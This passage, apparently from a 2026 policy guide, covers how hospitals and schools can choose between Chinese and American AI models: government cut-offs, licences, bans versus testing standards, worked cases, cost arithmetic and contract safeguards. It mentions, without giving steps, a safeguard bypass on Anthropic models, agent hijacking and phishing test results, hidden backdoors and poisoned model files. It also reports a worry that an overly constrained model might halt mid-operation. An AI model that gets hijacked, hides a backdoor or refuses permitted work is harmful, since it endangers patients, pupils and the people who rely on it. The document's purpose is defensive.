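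The General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main purchasing schedule on the day of the president's order. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* lists the health department, whose staff could ask Claude questions, among the agencies affected. On 26 March, a federal court in California paused the order, and GSA restored Anthropic's products after a 27-day interruption. On 27 August, the court permanently barred the government from enforcing the cut-off, ruling that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

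The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still stands. In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. A Washington appeals court upheld the decision 2–1 on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

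The Pentagon had relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law behind the DeepSeek order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely, but the court had not decided by 20 November. Meanwhile, a military hospital cannot use DeepSeek, because its owner is Chinese, or Claude, because of a dispute over weapons.

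An American supplier can defend itself in American courts, which is a real advantage over a Chinese developer. Anthropic won its first ruling within a month. But the hospital has to keep working during that month, and it has no part in the legal arguments on which the outcome depends.

### The June export order

The second cut-off affected users far beyond the federal government. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and expose the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

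The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Switching to another American company might not have helped a buyer that wanted the newest model, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Few hospitals can have suffered much, because the two models had been public for only days, too short a time for clinical checks, and the order did not name Anthropic's older models. The order's legal theory is more worrying for buyers. Mayer Brown points out that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. If the government's reading stands, export controls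 could interrupt any American AI service with foreign users.

### Europe, poorer countries and China

For a hospital in Lyon, American and Chinese suppliers are both foreign. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never experienced "the kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the June order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. The Decoder also found that European experts disagreed about what to do next.

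Running Chinese weights on a local server would protect the Lyon hospital from a decision in Washington, but the proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act could still require hospitals to remove components from high-risk suppliers. A European buyer that wants to avoid both risks can use Mistral or Apertus, but would have to accept any shortfall in quality.

In poorer countries, refusing a free model may realistically mean having no model. Sharma reports that Malaysia describes Chinese open models as "something you can control". In 2025 its government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have hedged by building on both American and Chinese base models.

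China is courting these countries. In July 2026, 29 of them became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a Chinese law professor who expects countries that accept free models to accept China's technical standards too. Countries also need computers to run these models, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). A health ministry without that money must use a small model or rent a foreign cloud.

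Chinese officials and scholars describe American AI much as American officials describe DeepSeek. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned users of unofficial resellers of American models that their data might be stored or poorly encrypted, and that they might get a different model from the one they paid for. The warning is sensible whatever the ministry's political motives, because some resellers offer Claude at a tenth of the official price, using accounts bought with stolen card details.

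Two Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang object to foreign closed models for three reasons: data leaves the country, nobody can inspect the model, and its owner can withdraw it. They add that a domestic closed model solves only the first two. An American hospital that relied on Claude in June would have faced the third problem.

### Licences that change with each release

Chinese developers can also strand their users, usually by changing the licence terms for the next model. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6, only very large products had to display the model's name. Sharma reports that the Kimi K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. That doesn't affect a hospital that runs K3 itself, but a hospital that uses K3 through a cloud company could lose the service if that company and Moonshot fail to agree. Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive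 commercial clause.

CEPA, an American think tank, warns that one of Tencent's licences prohibits any use that "violates or disrespects the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". CEPA thinks this could cover answers about Taiwan or the Cultural Revolution, and says that Chinese courts would hear any dispute. Tencent is unlikely to sue a school over an AI history tutor, but a school district's lawyer could reasonably refuse to accept the term. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models has also excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea, so an NHS hospital would not have permission to use them.

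Licence terms sometimes improve between versions. CEPA criticises DeepSeek V3's licence, which came with its own list of restrictions, but the newer V4.1-Flash uses the short MIT licence. A buyer needs to read the licence for the exact version it downloads, because the developer's reputation for openness may be based on a different version.

### What Beijing may allow

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and it has not decided when it would do so. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both "open source and openness" and "security and controllability". Webster reads the speech as evidence of an unresolved tension between these goals and warns against treating it as a promise of continued releases.

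Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one version at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Under his proposal, developers of basic models would only file paperwork, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. A model small enough to run on a school's workstation would presumably fall in the lowest tier, but the next flagship model might fall in a higher one.

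Cheung and Wang reported in August that this was still a proposal, although the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The ministry has since proposed the approval rule for sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert expect open releases to get automatic approval under that rule.

Beijing has good reasons to want the releases to continue. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models, and they attract customers who would not trust a Chinese hosted service. A product director at Z.ai said of American buyers that "people just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change the policy, because the state already monitors its internet closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason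 for a change. The models' hacking abilities are improving fast.

Companies may close their models before the government forces them to. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's technical staff argued in January for releasing weights in full, while managers cared more about income from the hosted service. Ten months later, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max.

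### What keeps working after a cut-off

Every request to a hosted service needs the company's servers and permission, but a hospital or school can run downloaded weights indefinitely without either. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, a hospital's copy of V4.1-Flash would process letters as it does today.

| Time since the supplier withdrew | Closed hosted service | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Every request fails | Nothing changes |
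| First months | The hospital works by hand or moves to an untested replacement | Other developers still patch the serving software, but nobody fixes the model's known weaknesses |
| After a year or more | The replacement is in use | The model knows nothing of new drugs and guidelines, and new hardware or software may no longer support it |

A hospital can slow this ageing by giving the model current guidelines with each request, but it can't replace a supplier's support as easily. Most hospitals buy finished products, and a software company may drop a Chinese model long before its weights become outdated. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think the ban could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose, even though it doesn't apply to them.

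American and European open-weight models remain usable for as long as Chinese ones. The 2026 cut-offs are therefore a strong argument for keeping an open model available, but a weaker one for choosing a Chinese model.

### The industry letter and its critics

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). CrowdStrike, which had published its warning about DeepSeek's code eight months earlier, also signed.

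The letter argues that open weights let hospitals, schools and businesses match a model to a task without paying frontier prices, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. It concedes that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one.

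Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that run on open models, so they have a financial interest. The letter also never mentions China. It makes a case for open weights in general and American ones in particular, so a hospital could agree with all of it and still choose an American model such as gpt-oss.

Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that open weights can be riskier than closed models because developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them. He disputes the claim that wide access must help defenders more than attackers. He fears a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to produce. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from less competition, but Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open models. He says criminals would ignore it and it would mainly protect American AI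 companies.

He proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would provide evidence about who benefits most from open weights, on which the letter's signatories and Amodei make opposite guesses. They would help a public buyer less, because a model could pass all three and still give a wrong dose or describe the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a parade.

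## How can a hospital or school decide?

A hospital or school can decide most cases by establishing what the model can read, what it can change, and whether a person checks its answers before anyone acts on them. The model's country of origin is decisive in fewer cases, mainly where a law names the developer or where pupils will ask about subjects that China censors.

Politicians and security specialists disagree about how much a model's country of origin should matter. Some would reject every model from a hostile country, some would hold all models to the same standard, and others would make the rule depend on how the model is used.

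### Refusing models by country of origin

In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would require the government to publish a list of AI models developed by foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). It would bar federal agencies from buying or using the listed models, with limited exemptions for research and critical work.

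The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report with the select committee on China (2026) gives a fuller argument for avoiding these models. The committees argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for customers to leave.

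No available test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor, which supports this position. To judge that risk, a buyer has to decide how far to trust the supplier, based on its ownership, its home country's law and its conduct as well as tests of its product. A developer that can't refuse its own government deserves less trust. A school office can also follow the rule without knowing what agent hijacking is.

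A rule based on a model's country of origin works worst when an approved American model has the same weakness as a banned Chinese one. In CAISI's 2025 tests, attackers got OpenAI's gpt-oss to send phishing emails as often as they did with DeepSeek's model, yet the rule would let a hospital connect gpt-oss to its email. The rule would also stop a school from using an offline copy of Qwen to plan its timetable, though it is unclear that this would protect anyone.

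Many of the usual objections to bans don't apply to a public buyer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a national ban would weaken companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, but a hospital that declines one product is unlikely to do either. The Atlantic Council article against a ban accepts that the government may decline to buy particular AI products. It also raises the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A hospital with an exclusion policy would have to answer the same question about every AI product it buys.

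### Holding every model to the same standard

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for standards rather than bans in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (War on the Rocks, April 2026). He argues that nobody could enforce a ban, because anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites. A broad ban would also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no link to Chinese intelligence.

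Fedasiuk would instead have NIST certify model weights, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods. Any model offered through an American cloud company would need a minimum score on safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks. AI services would also have to disclose where they process and store users' data.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, from August 2026, proposes testing all models for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control before they reach the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. The article notes that China's pre-launch checks already apply to foreign models.

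A common standard measures weaknesses directly, so a supplier can't get around it by replacing DeepSeek with Qwen. It also rewards improvement. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested alongside it, but a hospital that judged only by origin would treat them all alike.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest problem for certification. Fedasiuk concedes that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. A military hospital worried that an enemy might wait years to use one would learn little from knowing that a model had passed. The proposed national tests also leave out most of what an ordinary buyer needs to know, such as whether the model misreads doses.

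Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published the same month, is more confident about testing. It says evaluators can measure backdoors, although Microsoft's scanner missed about one in eight of the simplest kind. It also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a standard for trustworthy AI. Nobody has written that standard yet, and GLM-5.2's hijacking results suggest that the prediction may be wrong about some parts of it.

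### Varying the rule with the use

Several security specialists quoted in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* would base the decision on what the model will be used for. Assaf Morag of the security company Flare would ask where the model runs, what data leaves the organisation, who operates the machines, how updates arrive and whether outsiders can audit the model. Sai Molige of Forescout thinks there is a strong cost argument for using Chinese models for general work on non-sensitive data, provided the buyer hosts and audits the model itself.

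Some companies already work this way. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The company says most of its AI is American and that it uses its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

Supporters of common standards also make exceptions for sensitive work. Fedasiuk would bar federal contractors from using any model that processes data on servers within reach of an adversary government. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

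The case for this approach is that the same model file can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The referral assistant, for example, is much riskier when it can update records and send email.

The approach fails when the use changes and nobody reviews the decision. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. Similarly, hospital staff might approve a model in March for summarising anonymous records, find it useful, and connect it to live records by October.

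A rule that varies with use is still best for a single hospital or school, because the institution controls the model's permissions and knows its own work. It needs to treat any new data source or permission as a new decision. It should set minimum tests for every model and give more weight to a model's origin where tests can't determine the risk.

### Seven questions, in order

A buyer can ask the following questions about any AI product. The list starts with two that can rule a product out before anyone spends money on testing.

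1. Does a law, funding condition or contract forbid it? If so, the buyer stops, however safe the use.
2. What is the base model? A buyer that faces a ban can't finish the first question without this answer. If the supplier can't or won't name the model, the buyer should choose another product.
3. What can the model read? The answer should cover every connected system, as well as the text that users type.
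4. What can it do? Sending, changing and deleting all count, including when another system does them automatically in response to the model's output.
5. Who checks its output before it affects anyone? The person needs enough time and knowledge to disagree with it.
6. How would a wrong answer show? Some errors cause an obvious problem within minutes, and others look like good work.
7. How fast could the buyer replace it? The answer should come from a rehearsal, since suppliers tend to be optimistic.

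A hospital or school should not use a model if its mistakes could do serious harm, look correct and reach people unchecked. Buyers can often change one of these three conditions by redesigning the product, and should try that before rejecting it.

The law may change during a contract. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that would widen the restrictions on government buyers. Neither had become law by mid-October.

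The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from buying models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and covers models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A military hospital that replaced DeepSeek with a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen might therefore have to replace that model too.

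The question about the base model may become easier to answer, because the Trump administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post. A buyer under a ban needs only the model's name to know whether the product is lawful, so *Test, Standardize, Restrict* goes too far in arguing that labels would be meaningless without public test results. A buyer that faces no ban would need the test results as well.

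### Four cases

Suppose a county hospital and a state school each consider two products. No law forbids them, and the supplier has named a Qwen model as the base of all four. The remaining questions produce different answers:

| Question | Offline summaries | Live-records agent | History tutor | Timetable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | De-identified records | Any patient's record | Pupils' questions and essays | Codes for staff, rooms and classes |
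| What can it do? | Write summaries | Change records and send messages | Answer pupils directly | Propose a timetable |
| Who checks? | A researcher reads a sample | Nobody, until after the change | Nobody, until after the pupil reads it | The deputy head |
| How do errors show? | By comparison with the original records | Sometimes only when a patient comes to harm | Seldom, because slanted answers read well | Quickly, as clashes |
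| Time to replace | Days | Months | Weeks | A day |
| Verdict | Use | Refuse this design | Refuse | Use |

The hospital wants the offline summaries for a study of why patients return within a month of going home. Staff have removed names and other identifying details from 20,000 old discharge records, and the model runs on a machine with no network connection. The hospital can go ahead because the model can't send anything out and nobody uses its summaries to treat a patient.

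Removing names doesn't always hide a person's identity. A note about the only local case of a rare disease may identify the patient to anyone who lives nearby, so the hospital should protect the machine as if the records still had names. A researcher should also compare at least 300 random summaries with the originals. If none contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, but the whole set could still contain up to 200 bad summaries. That error rate may be acceptable for finding a broad pattern, but not for choosing which patients to call back.

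The hospital should reject the live-records agent because it can change a patient's record before anyone sees the change. It should refuse the same design with an American model too, since attackers in a public contest hijacked all 13 models they tried. It could ask the supplier for a version that opens one record at a time, drafts a change and waits for a clinician to approve it. The hospital could then compare Qwen with other models on accuracy and resistance to hijacking. If an American open model did better and cost the same to run, the hospital would have no reason to choose Qwen.

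The school should refuse the history tutor because a 13-year-old would read its answers with nobody to correct them, and a slanted answer can look as good as an accurate one. Starting from another model would avoid much of the work of testing for the slant, writing instructions to correct it and repeating both with every new version. Small models from outside China run on similar hardware. The school would still need to ask the other model the same questions about modern history. The subjects to test depend on the school. A teacher in Tallinn should include the Baltic states, because *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about them.

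The educator davidpblross, who has worked in China many times, avoids Chinese models partly because of the likely political reaction. Parents might object to a tool they associate with Beijing, and the district might blame the teacher who introduced it. Running the model on the school's own server would protect pupils' data but might not prevent that dispute. A school that chooses a Chinese model for any subject should approve it formally, so that one teacher isn't held responsible for the choice. A maths tutor would be a better candidate because a teacher or an ordinary program can check many of its answers.

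The timetable assistant is acceptable because its mistakes are easy to see and fix. An ordinary program can check whether a proposed timetable puts a teacher in two rooms at once, and the deputy head can reject it. The school should leave out the reasons for requests, which the model doesn't need. For example, staff can enter that teacher 14 is unavailable on Fridays without mentioning that the teacher has hospital treatment then.

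A legal ban could still reverse this decision. If the assistant ran on DeepSeek, a school run by the federal Bureau of Indian Education would have to remove it or get an exception, even though it handles nothing more sensitive than room numbers. The school would also have to reconsider if the supplier offered to connect the assistant to pupils' records so it could plan around their medical needs.

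### What a forced removal would cost

A buyer can compare the savings from a Chinese model with the cost of having to replace it. In an invented example, a hospital saves $120,000 a year by using a Chinese model instead of the best alternative. If a new law, a sanction or a supplier's decision forced it to switch, it would spend $400,000 to install another model, repeat clinical tests and retrain staff.

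Let p be the chance of a forced removal in any one year. The average yearly cost of that risk is p × $400,000. The hospital breaks even when this equals the saving:

p = $120,000 ÷ $400,000 = 30%

If the yearly chance of a forced removal is 10%, the risk costs the hospital $40,000 a year on average, and the hospital is still $80,000 ahead. At 40%, the risk costs $160,000 a year and the hospital loses $40,000. If the yearly chance stayed at 30%, the hospital would have an 83% chance of a forced removal within five years.

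The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Removal comes in January, so the hospital loses that year's saving | 23% |
| The hospital spends $20,000 a year on keeping a replacement ready, which cuts the removal cost to $150,000 | 67% |
| The alternative has its own 5% yearly chance of a forced switch at the same cost | 35% |
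| An American open model would do the job, so the Chinese model saves only $10,000 | 2.5% |

The last row will be the most realistic for many buyers because self-hosting removes most of the price difference. If the saving is small, even a slight chance of having to remove the model outweighs it.

The alternative also carries some risk. The June export order on Anthropic's models interrupted access rather than ending it permanently, but a hospital without a replacement could have faced some of the same costs.

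Nobody has good data for p, but it is clearly higher for a federal hospital than for a county one. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports the House committees' warning that removing Chinese models across the economy could take years and cost taxpayers billions. A hospital can infer little about its own costs from that warning, because they depend on how many of its products use the model and how well it has prepared.

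If Beijing instead restricted new releases, the hospital could keep using the model it has but might have no successor to replace it with, so it should assume fewer years of savings.

This arithmetic's largest omission is harm to patients and pupils. Suppose the hospital's model makes 100,000 record changes a year, and it harms one more patient per 10,000 changes than the alternative would. That is ten more patients harmed each year, or one for every $12,000 saved. A clean test on 3,000 cases couldn't rule out a difference that small. The hospital keeps the saving while the patients bear the harm, so a calculation based on the hospital's budget would leave that harm out. For a school, a year of misleading history lessons has no obvious price.

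A buyer should therefore compare costs only among models that have passed the earlier questions. It should also consider how a sudden switch could affect patients, since staff may have to work by hand or use a tool they barely know.

### What to put in the contract and the system

The contract should require a model bill of materials that names the base model. It should also require thirty days' notice of any change, so that the buyer has time to repeat its tests, and allow the buyer to leave without a penalty if the new version fails. The contract also needs to specify who pays if the law forces the buyer to remove the model. The supplier should pay if it named the wrong base model.

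These terms matter because other companies may accept little responsibility. Fedasiuk writes that no regulatory framework assigns liability to people who poison models or to the sites that distribute them. Buying through a large cloud company doesn't necessarily solve this. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says that models the company doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer.

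An annex to the contract should list a checksum for every file the product loads. The software should recalculate the checksums each time it starts and stop if any has changed. The list must include templates and settings as well as weights. In 2025, Pillar Security reported a way to hide malicious instructions in a format used by 1.5 million model files, but Hugging Face declined to classify it as a security issue, according to Fedasiuk. If the supplier hosts the model, it has to run these checks and give the buyer the results, which are weaker evidence than a check the buyer runs itself.

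The firewall should block all outgoing traffic except to a short written list of destinations. Every few months, a technician should try to send a harmless test file from the machine to confirm that the block works. The assistant also needs its own account. If it uses a doctor's login, the hospital can't limit its access separately or tell from the records whether the doctor or the software made a change. The hospital should set access limits in the account's permissions, because a model may not follow written instructions.

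Local tests should use the buyer's own letters, lessons and languages, and staff should repeat them after every change. The buyer should withhold some test cases from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the product to pass them.

Logs should record the model's version, its input and output, and any action it took. If someone later finds a fault in one version, the hospital can identify every patient whose letter came from it. The logs will contain patient data, so they need a deletion date and the same protection as patient records.

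A replacement should come from a different developer, and it is not tested until it has passed the same local tests as the current model. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to list which business processes would fail if a particular model became unavailable, and to rehearse losing it. A hospital could switch the assistant off for one quiet morning and see whether staff can use the replacement. The Cloud Security Alliance, quoted by ITPro, warns that organisations without a tested open-weight fallback are at a disadvantage during a cyberattack, when a closed model may refuse to help investigate.

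### What a small school can do itself

A school with one part-time technician can't do all of this. It can use several of the protections without specialist help, and a school district, regional health body or national service could provide the others:

| Protection | A small school | A shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ask for the base model in writing and reject products without an answer | Write standard contract terms and keep a register of suppliers' answers |
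| Fixed hashes | Ask the supplier for its check results | Verify the files and publish their hashes |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Use the assistant offline where possible | Configure and test the firewall |
| Limited permissions | Leave email and pupil records disconnected | Supply safe default settings |
| Local tests | Have teachers write and mark thirty questions | Test for hijacking and jailbreaks, including on compressed copies |
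| Logging | Read a sample of answers each term | Store the logs securely and watch for unusual activity |
| Tested replacement | Keep a manual method, such as last year's timetable | Keep a second model installed and tested |

Larger hospitals can manage most of the shared-service column themselves, though not a search for backdoors.

Shared testing would be fairly cheap. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year could give CAISI a robust testing capacity, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Divided among the roughly 13,000 school districts and 6,000 hospitals in the United States, that is about $3,200 a year each, far less than hiring one specialist would cost.

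Buyers also need the results in time. The article's author, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but that the Commerce Department did not publish the results for months. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out within days. A national service should have a publication deadline, because a hospital may install a free model long before an official report appears.

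Until a school has access to a service like this, it should limit itself to uses like the timetable assistant, where its own staff can spot mistakes and go back to the old method the same day.
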